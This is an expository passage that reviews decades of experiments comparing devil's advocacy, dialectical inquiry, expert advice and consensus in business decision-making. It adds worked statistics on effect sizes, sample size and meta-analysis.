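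where S is the standard deviation of the predictions, √(v₁² + v₂² + v₃²), and T is the standard deviation of the answers, √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + the variance of e). In the example T is exactly 1. Someone who knew the true weights would score 0.84 and could do no better, because of the error. The expert scores (0.36 + 0.25 + 0.36) / 1.43, which is 0.68.

In a 1965 experiment that Holzworth summarises, Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people no advice, only 200 trials in which they made predictions from three cues and saw the results. The best weights for the cues were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the participants ended up using about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. Their predictions correlated about 0.73 with the answers, which was 88 per cent of the best possible correlation of 0.83.

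The table gives the expected scores of four imaginary readers when the true weight of debt changes but both reports stay the same. The last reader ignores all advice, learns from the results, and reaches 88 per cent of the best possible score, as the people in the 1965 experiment did.

| What the reader does | Expert right (debt weight 1.2) | Truth halfway (0.3) | Counter-report right (−0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
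| Follows the report | 0.93 | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| Follows the counter-report | −0.07 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Averages the two | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Ignores both and learns from results | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The table has no row for a critique, because a critic who doubts the weight on debt does not have to supply another. A reader who takes the doubt seriously then has to find the weight by watching the results, so the bottom row is a rough stand-in. By that estimate, a reader persuaded by the critic loses 0.11 if the expert was right, gains 0.06 if the expert had exaggerated, and gains 0.84 if the expert had the effect of debt backwards. A successful challenge is therefore worthwhile unless experts are nearly always right.

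The counter-report is much riskier. It helps when it happens to be correct, or when the truth lies between it and the original and the reader can combine the two. A reader who picks the wrong one does very badly.

### What the students did

The first results concerned conflicting advice in general. Simko describes two experiments that Cosier published with Thomas Ruble and John Aplin in 1978. In the first, 84 MBA students made three sets of predictions, with other predictions as advice. The researchers made the advice conflict in some sets and roughly agree in others. The students thought the conflicting advice more helpful, but their predictions were no more accurate with it. This is a reason to doubt the field studies, which relied on such opinions.

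Cosier's solo paper from that year, *The Effects of Three Potential Aids for Making Strategic Decisions on Prediction Accuracy*, framed the question in terms of the report, the critique and the counter-report. Chanin and Shapiro's summary of this and the related prediction studies is that dialectical inquiry did worse than the other two methods or, at best, as well. They favoured dialectical methods themselves, so there is no reason to suspect them of exaggerating the poor results.

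In *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*, Schwenk and Cosier (1980) gave each of 96 business undergraduates one of the three kinds of advice and had them predict the price/earnings ratio from the three financial cues. They favored the critique. Their explanation, which Simko quotes, was that a counter-plan pushes the reader to choose between two contradictory plans, while a critique "encourages the planner to examine the assumptions underlying the expert's plan". A reader who finds those assumptions doubtful may then work out better ones from the data.

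Schwenk and Cosier were suggesting that readers of a critique behave like the bottom row of the table, and that readers of a counter-report behave like one of the top two rows when they should behave like the third. Older psychological work makes this fairly plausible. In another 1965 experiment in Holzworth's list, Todd and Hammond had 72 undergraduates estimate a number from three features of a drawing. Telling the students how much weight they were giving each feature, and how much each deserved, helped them more than giving them the right answer after every trial. People do seem to need to attend to the weights, but Todd and Hammond supplied the correct ones, which a critic in a company doesn't have.

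Schwenk ran the experiment again in 1982 with a fourth condition, in which students received both a critique and a counter-plan. According to Simko, the critique alone and the combination both beat the counter-plan alone and the unchallenged report. So students who read only the counter-plan in the earlier studies may have done worse only because they lacked the critique's list of reasons to doubt the first plan. Chanin and Shapiro objected that a real dialectical debate already contains this criticism, since each side attacks the other's case. In their view, Schwenk's counter-plan condition left out half of dialectical inquiry, and his combined condition restored it under a new name. The objection seems right, so the poor scores in the "dialectical" condition are evidence about unexplained contradiction more than about the procedure Mason designed.

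### When the expert is right and when the expert is wrong

A manager considering whether to appoint a critic doesn't know whether the proposal is sound, so the results for good advice and for bad advice each matter.

The second of the 1978 experiments comes closest to an answer. Each of 108 business undergraduates managed a small shop that sold two products, and made eight rounds of decisions on price, product mix, advertising and sales promotion. The researchers built three different markets and did not tell the students which one they were in. After the second round, the students received a plan, a plan with a critique, a plan with a counter-plan, or nothing. In all three markets, students who received the plan with a critique made more profit than those who received the plan alone or with a counter-plan.

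Simko does not say which market suited the expert's plan. In all three, however, students who read the critique did better than those who saw the plan unchallenged, so the critique did no harm even if the plan was sound in any of them. The critique's readers beat students who received no advice in only two of the markets. In the third, those without advice did at least as well by watching what sold.

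In *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance* (1980), Cosier compared the critique with the counter-report in three decision-making contexts and at three levels of goal difficulty. Across all contexts, the two methods did not differ significantly, but context appeared to matter for people who had the counter-report. The table would lead one to expect this, since its second row ranges from −0.07 to 0.87 while the bottom row hardly changes. A counter-report makes a claim about the world, so it helps the reader when the claim is true and hurts when it is false. An effect of difficult goals on decision quality appeared only when Cosier divided the participants by how relevant and meaningful they found the goals.

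Bad advice may also do lasting damage if nobody challenges it early. Peterson, Hammond and Summers ran another experiment in which 29 nurses made predictions from three cues. The cues had weights of two-thirds, one-third and zero for the first 100 trials, and the researchers reversed the weights for the next 100. The nurses had the cues in the right order of importance within the first 20 trials. Holzworth reports that after the reversal they did not get the order right until the third block of 20, so relearning took more than twice as long as the original learning. The parallel with bad advice is loose, because the nurses had learned the old weights from experience and not from an expert. Still, participants who start with an expert's wrong weights may well be slower to find the right ones than those who start with none, and a critique could remove this handicap.

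None of this shows that people who read a critique can tell a good report from a bad one. They may just trust every report a little less. In that case, whether the critique helps depends on how often the expert is wrong, and it would lead to worse decisions at a firm with an excellent planning department.

### Objective and carping critics

Readers may also respond to the tone of a critique. An objective critic questions the assumptions without emotion, while a carping critic attacks them in an emotional, fault-finding way. In the invented pump firm, an objective critic might write, "The plan assumes that demand will grow by 8 per cent a year, but two large customers have just asked for shorter contracts." A carping critic might write that only a planner who had never met a customer could believe in 8 per cent, which questions the same assumption but insults the planner and leaves out the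 evidence.

Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making*, compared objective criticism with carping criticism. Participants worked alone, in groups around a table, or in groups that communicated by computer. All received the criticism on paper, as a consultant's report, so no group member had to play the critic. Participants who read the objective version made better decisions than those who read the carping one. People working alone and groups on computers developed and considered more solutions than groups that met in person.

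Groups that received a carping report and met face to face considered the fewest alternatives and reached the poorest solutions, yet they needed the fewest rounds of voting to agree. A manager who judged the critique by how smoothly the meeting went would therefore have picked the wrong version. Valacich and Schwenk concluded that a devil's advocate should be objective however the group communicates. The quick agreement is surprising, since one might expect a carping report to start an argument. Perhaps the members found it easy to unite against an unpleasant outsider, or perhaps they wanted the meeting to end.

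This result limits what we can infer when a devil's advocate fails in any of these experiments. The researcher writes the critique, and if it is bad-tempered or weak, the method itself will look poor. The same is true of a weak counter-report.

### Company cases, on paper and on tape

Choosing a strategy differs from predicting a ratio because the planner must also think of the options. For *A Critical View of Dialectical Inquiry as a Tool in Strategic Planning* (1980), Cosier and Aplin mailed a case and a committee's report to planners from the United Way of America, a charity, who each wrote a plan in reply. Judges gave the most consistently low ratings to plans from people who had received a plan and a counter-plan, and complained that these plans were too cautious. This did not surprise Simko, since each planner had worked alone with no one to argue with. Caution is a natural response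 to two experts who contradict each other, so the judges may have been wrong to mark it down.

Schwenk's *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984) compared written and videotaped advice. Participants produced alternative strategies and a recommendation for a company. Some received an expert's advice alone, others received it with a critique or a counter-plan, and a control group received no advice. Schwenk counted strategic alternatives, which concern the direction of the whole company (such as entering a new market), separately from functional alternatives, which concern one department (such as changing the advertising).

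People who read the critique produced more strategic alternatives than those who read the report alone or the counter-plan, but fewer functional alternatives than the control group. The critique may have shifted their attention from departmental details to the main question, which is desirable in a strategic exercise. But people who watched the expert or the two conflicting plans on videotape also produced fewer functional alternatives than the control group. Some kinds of advice may narrow what people think about, whether or not anyone challenges it.

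Schwenk sensibly used videotape to try to make the advice more vivid, since executives usually hear proposals from a person. The results are hard to interpret. The critique reduced the number of functional ideas when it was written, and the counter-plan did so when it was videotaped. With three kinds of advice, two media and several outcomes, some differences will appear by chance, so I would not build a theory on this pattern.

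The critique reduced the effect of the expert's report on people's final recommendations, but the counter-plan did not. People who received either kind of challenge were still more satisfied with the process than people who had only the expert's advice. As with the MBA students in 1978, satisfaction with the challenge was not evidence that it had worked.

### Order of presentation and the choice of task

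By 1984 the prediction studies had produced enough mixed results for other researchers to suspect their design. Schweiger and Finger (1984) ran their own experiment and found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the outcome. They concluded that this and the earlier inconsistent findings raised serious questions about how researchers had put the two methods into practice.

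Reading order could affect the results, because the expert's report comes first and the critique or counter-report follows. If people are influenced more by what they read last, readers of a counter-report will lean towards its weights. In the halfway column of the table, this takes them from a possible 0.84 towards 0.44, which makes dialectical inquiry look bad. If people stick to what they read first, the counter-report will hardly affect them, and they will score about the same as people who read the report alone. Neither result would be strong evidence about the merits of debating opposite assumptions. A researcher can check for this by giving half the participants the documents in the reverse order, but the check works only for dialectical inquiry, because a critique makes little sense before the report it criticises. Cosier's 1980 experiment had a related problem, because the order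 in which participants met the three contexts also made a difference.

The choice of task can also determine the result. In the table, following the expert is best in the first column, averaging the reports is best in the second, and learning from results beats both in the third. An honest experimenter with sound statistics who used only one column could show that the expert approach, dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy was best, depending on the column. Using several columns is better, but then the overall average depends on how many trials come from each, and nobody knows how often real plans are right, half right or backwards.

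The task also may not have been a fair test of a method meant for ill-structured problems. Predicting a number from three given cues is highly structured, since the participant does not have to decide what the problem is, what information to look for or what would count as success. When participants get feedback, it is also far better than what a company gets. A student can learn the weights from 200 results in an afternoon, while a firm that builds a factory finds out once, some years later, whether it was a mistake.

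### What a solitary reader misses

Someone who reads a critique cannot question the critic, and the expert cannot reply to the critique. The reader may therefore reject a good report over an objection the expert could have answered in a sentence, or accept a bad one because the critic could not pursue the objection. Chanin and Shapiro thought this kind of controlled laboratory setting was unsuitable for comparing methods based on conflict.

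The reader also does not build the opposing case, and so cannot discover anything by building it. The researcher prepared both that case and the critique beforehand, knowing where the expert's report was weak, whereas a real critic may miss those weaknesses. The experiments therefore probably overstate the value of devil's advocacy in one respect, since they test a carefully prepared critique rather than a colleague's ability to produce one.

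A person reading alone also cannot learn anything that is missing from the two documents, such as the sales director's rumour in the pump example. But that person has no superior to please or colleague to offend, and so can freely side with the critic.

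## Experiments with groups that debate a business decision

A group can argue back, unlike a solitary reader. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan tested whether such groups make better decisions, and several later researchers copied their design.

### The 1986 experiment

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan asked groups of four MBA students to analyse a written business case. Some groups used dialectical inquiry, some devil's advocacy and some consensus. Every group handed in its recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Management teachers and researchers rated these separately, and the students answered a questionnaire about the decision and the group.

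According to Simko, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, but not better recommendations. Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more eager to keep working together and more willing to accept their group's decision.

One would expect the dialectical groups to lead on assumptions, since their procedure centres on them. It is more surprising that this work did not produce better recommendations than those of the groups with a critic. Perhaps, as Cosier had suspected, a group can get most of the benefit for its decision without a counter-plan. Still, the counter-plan helped much more here than in the reading experiments, where it often did no good. This supports Chanin and Shapiro's objection that reading two conflicting documents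 is a poor substitute for having people attack each other's case.

The consensus procedure has strict instructions, so the conflict procedures beat a fairly careful discussion. But the experiment can't show that conflict caused the better results. In both conflict procedures, one pair writes a plan while the other takes no part. People who are new to a plan may notice things its writers no longer see, even if nobody tells them to attack it. The researchers could have tested this by having the second pair in some groups read the plan and only offer help.

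### Middle managers and practice

MBA students working on a written case are close to the "naive subjects" whom Mitroff had dismissed. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers who took part in strategic planning, and had them use the procedures more than once.

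Both conflict procedures again led to better decisions than consensus. Managers who used them reported rethinking their own assumptions and recommendations more than managers in consensus groups did, but they accepted their groups' decisions less readily. The main results of 1986 therefore hold for people with planning experience. However, Schweiger and colleagues found no differences between the two conflict procedures, so they did not replicate dialectical inquiry's earlier advantage on assumptions.

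The earlier lead may have been due to chance, or students may need more help with assumptions. Simko mentions a 1986 study in which Isenberg had managers and students think aloud about a business case. The managers began to form a plan sooner and asked for less specific information. People who already know where such plans tend to fail may question the same assumptions under either procedure.

With experience, the managers made better decisions, rethought more, reacted more favourably and finished sooner. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry therefore probably seem slower and more unpleasant in a first session than they would be in regular use. But the gains came with experience of all three approaches, including consensus, so they are not a reason to prefer the two that rely on conflict. A board that holds one formal debate a year may also never get enough practice to improve.

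### Groups compared with their own members

A group may produce a good plan only because one able member would have produced it alone. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) checked for this in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* by comparing the quality of each group's work with the quality of its individual members' work.

Consensus groups did not do significantly better than their average member, let alone their best. Taken at face value, this means that a firm could have got about as good a plan from one member picked at random. Groups with a devil's advocate beat their average member on both assumptions and recommendations, and beat their best member on recommendations. Dialectical groups beat their best member on both.

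It is hard for a group to outscore its best member. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the best of four people will on average score about one standard deviation above the mean. Some of that lead will be luck, because the researchers can identify the best member only from the ratings. The debating groups had a second attempt at the problem, but so did the consensus groups, which gained nothing measurable from it.

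Schweiger and Sandberg concluded that the conflict procedures make better use of individual members' abilities. In the invented pump firm, for example, a consensus discussion might pass over the sales director's rumour and settle on what most directors already think. A colleague who has to oppose the plan has a reason to ask the sales director more about it.

Whether high-conflict procedures help should depend on the task. Tung and Quaddus (2001), in *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches*, cite a 1993 experiment by Murrell and colleagues that compared three kinds of task. The procedures improved decisions on disjunctive tasks, in which the group must pick one answer and so can do as well as its best member. They worsened results on additive tasks, in which the group's output is the sum of its members' contributions, and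 made no difference on conjunctive tasks, in which the weakest member limits the group. Choosing a strategy is mostly a disjunctive task, but carrying it out is often more like an additive or conjunctive one.

### Teams that ran simulated firms

Chanin and Simko repeated the 1986 design but replaced the written case with a computer simulation called the Executive Game. Sixteen groups of four business students played during a semester, and eight groups of four experienced managers played during one day. The groups used dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy, consensus or no set procedure. The researchers watched the groups in their breakout rooms and videotaped some discussions at random to check that the groups followed their instructions.

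The dialectical groups set aside significantly more money for plant and research than any of the others. The results on satisfaction are more interesting, because higher spending need not mean better planning. Chanin and Simko used the 1986 study's questionnaire and predicted, as that study implied, that conflict would leave people less satisfied. But both students and managers were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy than with consensus, and they found the dialectical debate exhilarating.

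The game itself may explain some of this. A group that analyses a case argues for a few hours and never learns whether it was right. In a game, the members see results, adjust their plans and argue again, so they get the practice that improved the managers' reactions in 1989 and some evidence that the arguing was useful. People also expect to compete in a game.

Simko's own experiments, with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, went beyond spending to measure return on investment and cost per unit. They compared consensus, dialectical inquiry and dialectical exchange, the variant in which each subgroup argues for the other's plan. Both dialectical methods outperformed consensus and performed about equally well, but members of the exchange groups perceived significantly less conflict. If that result holds up, much of the strain of a debate comes from defending one's own plan, and a group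 can avoid that strain without making worse decisions.

### A critic or a counter-plan

Studies comparing the two conflict procedures disagree about which works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave 25 groups an ill-structured planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than the dialectical groups, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to produce their plans.

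Stone and colleagues had also sorted the participants by cognitive complexity, roughly how many separate considerations a person brings to a question and how well the person connects them, and put high and low scorers in separate groups. High-scoring groups made more recommendations. Low-scoring groups with a devil's advocate made worse recommendations than all the others, and a few of their members did more of the talking.

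Devil's advocacy doesn't help the critic decide where to look for faults in a plan, whereas a person writing a counter-plan at least has a list of assumptions to reverse. A critic with little to say may leave the group with a damaged plan and nothing better. If Stone and colleagues are right, a manager should care more about who plays the devil's advocate than about whether to have one.

In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) compared the two procedures with an expert's unchallenged advice, in groups that met in person and groups that communicated by computer. Groups using devil's advocacy developed and considered more solutions to a business case than groups using dialectical inquiry or expert advice, and they chose better solutions. Computer groups considered more solutions than in-person groups and liked the process better, but they needed more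 rounds of voting to agree. Both were equally satisfied with the decision. This experiment was separate from Valacich and Schwenk's study of carping critics.

Research on computer-supported groups has mostly found neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry to be better than the other. Tung and Quaddus review three earlier experiments, by Tung in 1992, Tung and Heminger in 1993, and Lee and colleagues in 1995. None found a significant difference between the two methods, though in each experiment at least one of them did better than consensus on assumptions or recommendations.

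Tung and Quaddus studied how the groups argued. They had 172 first-year students in Singapore divide a budget among projects and plan a strategy for a troubled college, using software that let them comment anonymously. Afterwards the students rated the conflict in their groups. The table gives average scores for the college task, with higher scores meaning more of what was measured.

| | Dialectical inquiry | Devil's advocacy | Consensus |
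|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict over the task | 32.8 | 36.7 | 31.4 |
| Conflict between people | 11.2 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Avoiding disagreement | 14.9 | 14.5 | 17.8 |
| How productive the conflict was | 40.8 | 42.9 | 37.9 |

Devil's advocacy produced more argument about the task than consensus did, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, with no more personal friction. Dialectical inquiry did not produce significantly more argument than consensus. Tung and Quaddus suggest that a one-way critique keeps the group focused on a single plan. Two subgroups that each have a plan may spend much of their time presenting to each other.

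The lack of extra friction is encouraging but may not carry over to a boardroom. The comments were anonymous, which makes it harder to take offence, and Tung and Quaddus think Singaporean students may be reluctant to criticise openly. The consensus groups had four members while the others averaged about five, so group size could explain part of the difference. The researchers did not measure how good the decisions were.

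### What the judges rated

In most of these experiments, a plan counts as "better" if a judge gave it a higher score. A strategy case has no correct answer, so the judge must decide whether the plan looks like the work of people who thought carefully. That judgment is useful, but it does not show whether the plan would succeed.

Suppose two groups of directors from the pump firm each submit a report recommending the second factory. The first report says in one line that rivals are unlikely to expand. The second lists this as an assumption, gives three reasons for it and notes that one-year contracts are a worrying sign. A judge who has never heard of the leased site would rightly score the second report higher, but the firm would build the factory and lose the same amount of money whichever report it followed.

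The procedures may also affect how well a group writes. A dialectical group drafts its assumptions more than once before handing in its final form, while a consensus group writes its own only once. Better phrasing could therefore raise the dialectical group's score on assumptions even if its beliefs about the company were no more accurate. Hiding the name of the procedure from the judges does not remove this advantage.

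Agreement between judges doesn't show that their ratings are accurate. Two professors who taught from the same textbooks may agree closely because they share a view of what a strategy should contain. If they prefer plans that state many assumptions, their ratings will favour procedures that make people list assumptions.

Simko also complained that a case gives everyone the same information and a fixed end. A group can usually exhaust a case in a few hours and never has to live with its choice. Schweiger and Sandberg acknowledged part of this, noting that their participants got all their information from one source, whereas strategic decision makers usually have to work out what information they need and where to find it.

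A simulation removes the need for judges, but its results depend on the programmer's idea of how markets work. If the program rewards early investment, a procedure that makes people invest early will score well. A better test might use real companies' past decisions, with the names changed, and score each assumption by whether it turned out to be true. One company's success depends too much on luck to show whether its whole strategy was good, but an assumption such as "no rival will open before us" can be checked against what happened.

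### How few groups there were

Each group makes only one decision, so even an experiment with many participants produces few results. In *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies*, Robertson (2002) put 72 undergraduates into groups of six and had 36 trained observers watch them. This produced 12 decisions, four each for devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and an unstructured search for consensus. Robertson found no significant differences in decision quality, in either kind of conflict or in commitment.

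A finding of no significant difference tells us very little when only four groups used each of the three procedures. A difference is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. With so few groups, the true difference between two procedures would have to be about 2.2 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Nearly every group using the better procedure would then have to outdo the average group using the worse one. A procedure could be well worth adopting and still show no significant advantage in most experiments of this size.

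The managers in the business game formed only two groups per procedure, which raises the difference that the experiment could reliably detect to almost 4 standard deviations. When an experiment this small finds a statistically significant difference, it usually overestimates it, because only a very large estimate can reach significance. Chanin and Simko's findings, especially those for managers, therefore deserve some caution. With 25 groups, Stone and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations between their two procedures, but they also divided the groups by cognitive complexity, which left about six groups for each combination of procedure and complexity.

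Some researchers get larger numbers by counting people instead of groups, as Tung and Quaddus did with their 172 students. But four people who have just sat through the same argument will give similar answers about it. If m is the number of people per group and ρ is the correlation between members' answers, then N people are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Groups in that experiment averaged 4.65 people. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, the 172 students would count as about 82. The larger differences in the table would probably survive this correction, but a borderline result might not.

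Small samples can explain much of the disagreement over whether a critic or a counter-plan is better. If the two are about equally good, a series of small experiments will mostly find no difference and will occasionally favour one or the other. The advantage of both over consensus seems better supported. Schweiger and colleagues found it first with students and then with managers, and other researchers found at least part of it in several computer-supported experiments.

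### What lower acceptance costs

Schweiger's experiments seem to show a trade-off for managers, in which debate improves a decision but makes people less willing to support it. Roberto teaches this trade-off and says that students who try the methods in class generally reach the same conclusion. The class is not a clean test, though, because everyone uses consensus first and then a conflict procedure on a different case.

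Later experiments make the trade-off look less certain. In *Structured Conflict and Consensus Outcomes in Group Decision-Making* (1995), Priem and colleagues had 19 groups use dialectical inquiry and 19 use the consensus approach on a realistic management problem. They predicted that open disagreement would leave people more united, and members of the dialectical groups did agree more with one another about the final decision, accept it more and feel more satisfied with the group.

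Fjermestad (2005), in *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, compared dialectical inquiry with consensus in groups that worked together online. The dialectical groups felt they had examined the problem more deeply, but the consensus groups accepted their decisions more and were more willing to work together again. Both kinds of group made equally effective decisions.

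The table sets these results beside the others that compared consensus with at least one conflict procedure.

| Experiment | Who did better on quality | Who was happier with the decision, process or group |
|---|---|---|
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986 | Both conflict procedures | Consensus |
| Schweiger and colleagues, 1989 | Both conflict procedures | Consensus |
| Chanin and Simko, 1991 | Dialectical inquiry, judged by investment | Both conflict procedures |
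| Tung, 1992 | Both conflict procedures, on assumptions | Both conflict procedures |
| Tung and Heminger, 1993 | Dialectical inquiry, on assumptions | Consensus |
| Lee and colleagues, 1995 | Both conflict procedures, on recommendations | Consensus, compared with dialectical inquiry |
| Priem and colleagues, 1995 | – | Dialectical inquiry |
| Robertson, 2002 | No difference | No difference |
| Fjermestad, 2005 | No difference | Consensus |

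Consensus never comes out ahead on quality, and it comes out ahead in only five of the nine comparisons in the last column. That column also combines different kinds of reactions. A person can enjoy a debate but dislike its result, or accept a decision but not want to see the other members again. Separating consensus as a procedure from consensus as an outcome makes Priem and colleagues' result easier to understand. People who talk until nobody objects may each leave with a different idea of what they agreed to. A debate that ends with a written list of surviving assumptions makes this less likely.

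When acceptance does fall, the harm depends on how members act afterwards. The book chapter *Discussing the effects of conflict on strategic decision making* warns that conflict can undermine the commitment a group needs to carry out its decision, and can threaten its cohesion in future ones. Suppose that, if fully carried out, the pump firm's debated plan would earn £10 million and the plan from a consensus discussion would earn £8 million. The debated plan then earns more as long as the directors carry it out more than 80 per cent as well as they would have carried out the other. A sales director who lost the argument and now delays every request could easily cost the firm more than the £2 million difference.

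But commitment is valuable only if the plan is good. If the directors agree happily on a factory that will stand half idle, their enthusiasm will get it built sooner and make the project harder to stop. Some reluctance may be sensible, because people who have just heard strong objections to a plan ought to be less sure of it than people who have heard none. A questionnaire will record their doubt as lower acceptance.

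The students who analysed cases also never had to carry out their decisions. Their groups would soon break up, and Simko points out that what they reported feeling about a decision may partly reflect how much they liked the course or the instructor. The teams in the business game did have to act on their decisions, and they were the ones who preferred the debate. None of these researchers studied whether the losing side in a real company was slow to carry out a debated decision.

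Roberto offers managers some ways to keep an argument from becoming personal, such as sticking to facts, naming shared goals, having someone make the decision if the group cannot agree, and looking for more than two views of each issue. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, however, both create exactly two sides, so one side usually loses.

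## Reviews and meta-analyses of the experiments

An experiment with a dozen groups can rarely show which procedure is better, but many small experiments together might. Some reviewers have assessed the studies in prose. Charles Schwenk, who had run several of the experiments, used meta-analysis, which the chapter *Meta-analysis* in the textbook *Experimentology* defines as "a method for combining effect sizes across different studies".

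### Effect sizes and pooling

Researchers need a common scale before they can combine a study that measured profit with one that used judges' ratings. The usual choice is the standardised mean difference, or d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores in the two conditions, and s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within a condition. If the conditions have n₁ and n₂ participants and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, then

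s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

Suppose judges give plans written with a critic an average of 6.2 out of 10 and plans written on expert advice alone an average of 5.6, with a standard deviation of 2 in both conditions. The effect size, d, is then 0.3. If the scores follow bell curves, a random plan from the critic condition will outscore one from the other condition about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the conditions did not differ. At a d of 0.8, the figure is 71 per cent. A manager who makes two or three large decisions a year would not notice an advantage of 0.3, though it could still be worth having.

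Single experiments of the usual size can't reliably detect it either. In 1980, Schwenk and Cosier divided 96 students among three kinds of advice, or about 32 for each if the split was even. With 32 people per condition and a true d of 0.3, the estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.49. A reviewer who counted the significant results in ten such experiments would find only about two, and might well decide that critics are useless. Pooling all ten cuts the margin to about ±0.16, enough to tell 0.3 from zero.

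### Schwenk's two meta-analyses

Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, used meta-analysis to settle a dispute over a set of strategic-management studies. The paper's conclusions differ from those of an earlier review of the same studies. The ten imaginary experiments show how two reviews can reach different conclusions from the same data.

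Schwenk published a fuller analysis in 1990, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. Devil's advocacy beat the expert approach overall. Mason had designed dialectical inquiry for ill-structured tasks, but Schwenk could not show that it beat the expert approach on them. Neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry beat the other.

Schwenk's results are consistent, even though a critic beats the expert, a counter-plan doesn't, and the critic doesn't beat the counter-plan. Suppose the pooled advantage over the expert were 0.30 for the critic and 0.15 for the counter-plan, each with a margin of error of 0.16. The critic's advantage would be clearly above zero, but the counter-plan's wouldn't. The difference between the two would be 0.15, with a similar margin, so it could also be zero. The results give some reason to prefer a critic to an unchallenged expert,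 but much less reason to prefer a critic to a counter-plan.

Schwenk seems to have come to view dialectical inquiry more favorably. Valacich and Schwenk (1995) summarized past research as showing that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group performance compared with expert advice. By contrast, De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cited the 1990 meta-analysis as finding that individuals made better judgments after exposure to a devil's advocate. The evidence for individuals comes largely from the reading experiments, in which the counter-plan did worst.

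### Why the baseline matters

Schwenk compared both procedures with the expert approach, so the result in favour of devil's advocacy means that a critic is better than no challenge. Most boards already discuss proposals, so they need to know whether a critic adds anything to discussion. Schweiger's team and later experimenters tested this by using consensus groups as the baseline. Schwenk's comparison is closer to the situation of someone deciding whether to accept a single answer from a machine.

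The size of the advantage also depends on how good the expert's advice is, as in the invented prediction task. Experimenters choose how wrong that advice will be, so a pooled effect size (d) partly reflects that choice.

### Attempts to reconcile the results

Meta-analysis did not settle the debate. Gary Katzenstein tried to reconcile the literature in *The Debate on Structured Debate: Toward a Unified Theory* (1996). A recent course text, *Improving deliberation*, cites him for the view that research on devil's advocates is mixed, and adds that any benefit seems to depend heavily on context. If so, a unified theory would have to explain which procedure works better in which contexts.

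Fjermestad's 2019 review sorts 52 studies by design, separating field cases from prediction tasks and passive experiments from active ones. Dialectical inquiry appears effective in the field studies, while the experiments favour devil's advocacy.

The field studies of dialectical inquiry had no control groups and never compared it with devil's advocacy, so they conflict with the laboratory experiments less than they seem to. The managers in the field studies might have found a good critic just as useful. But there must still be a reason dialectical inquiry looked so good in companies and often so poor in laboratories.

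**Active or passive participation.** Dialectical inquiry seems to do better when groups actively debate than in the reading experiments, but not better than devil's advocacy overall, so participation does not seem to be the whole explanation. Among experiments with active debate, dialectical inquiry led on assumptions in Schweiger's 1986 experiment and on investment in Chanin and Simko's business game. But Schweiger and colleagues found no difference between the procedures in 1989, and Tung and Quaddus reviewed three computer-supported experiments that also found none. In two other group experiments, devil's advocacy did better on at least one measure of quality.

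Some experiments also fall between the two categories. In *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making*, the study of carping critics, group members could argue with one another about the written critique but could not question its author.

The experiments also lacked the leaders that Fjermestad noticed in the field studies. A leader may get more from a counter-plan than a group of equals does, because a leader can choose it. President Johnson complained that George Ball criticised the war in Vietnam without offering one. The idea that leaders benefit more is plausible but has hardly been tested. In Chanin and Shapiro's experiment, a student played the company's president but had no real authority over the others. A proper test would compare devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in groups with and without a leader who has the power to decide.

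The highly structured prediction task may explain some of dialectical inquiry's poor early results, but it does not explain why Schwenk found no clear advantage over the expert on ill-structured tasks, where the technique should have done best. Researchers have also differed on which procedure suits which task. According to Tung and Quaddus, Herbert and Estes recommended devil's advocacy in 1977 for major strategic decisions in turbulent environments, where success is a matter of values. Mason intended dialectical inquiry for the same sort of decision.

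The best-supported explanation for the gap between field and laboratory results is that researchers judge success differently in the two settings. The same gap appeared within a single experiment, Cosier's 1978 study, in which MBA students liked conflicting advice but predicted no better with it. The students had no leader and did not debate, so neither leadership nor participation can explain the difference.

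Judges' ratings and measured accuracy may differ in the same way. *Improving deliberation* recounts an experiment by Sniezek and Henry (1989), in which groups of five students saw 14 months of sales figures for a campus shop and forecast the next month. The baseline was the average of the members' estimates. In some groups, the members then listed every reason sales might be higher or lower than that average, a method the researchers called "dialectic". This reduced the error by 1.3 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for ordinary consensus. Groups that picked one member to decide for them reduced it by 7.5 per cent, and the best members' own estimates were 11.6 per cent better than the average.

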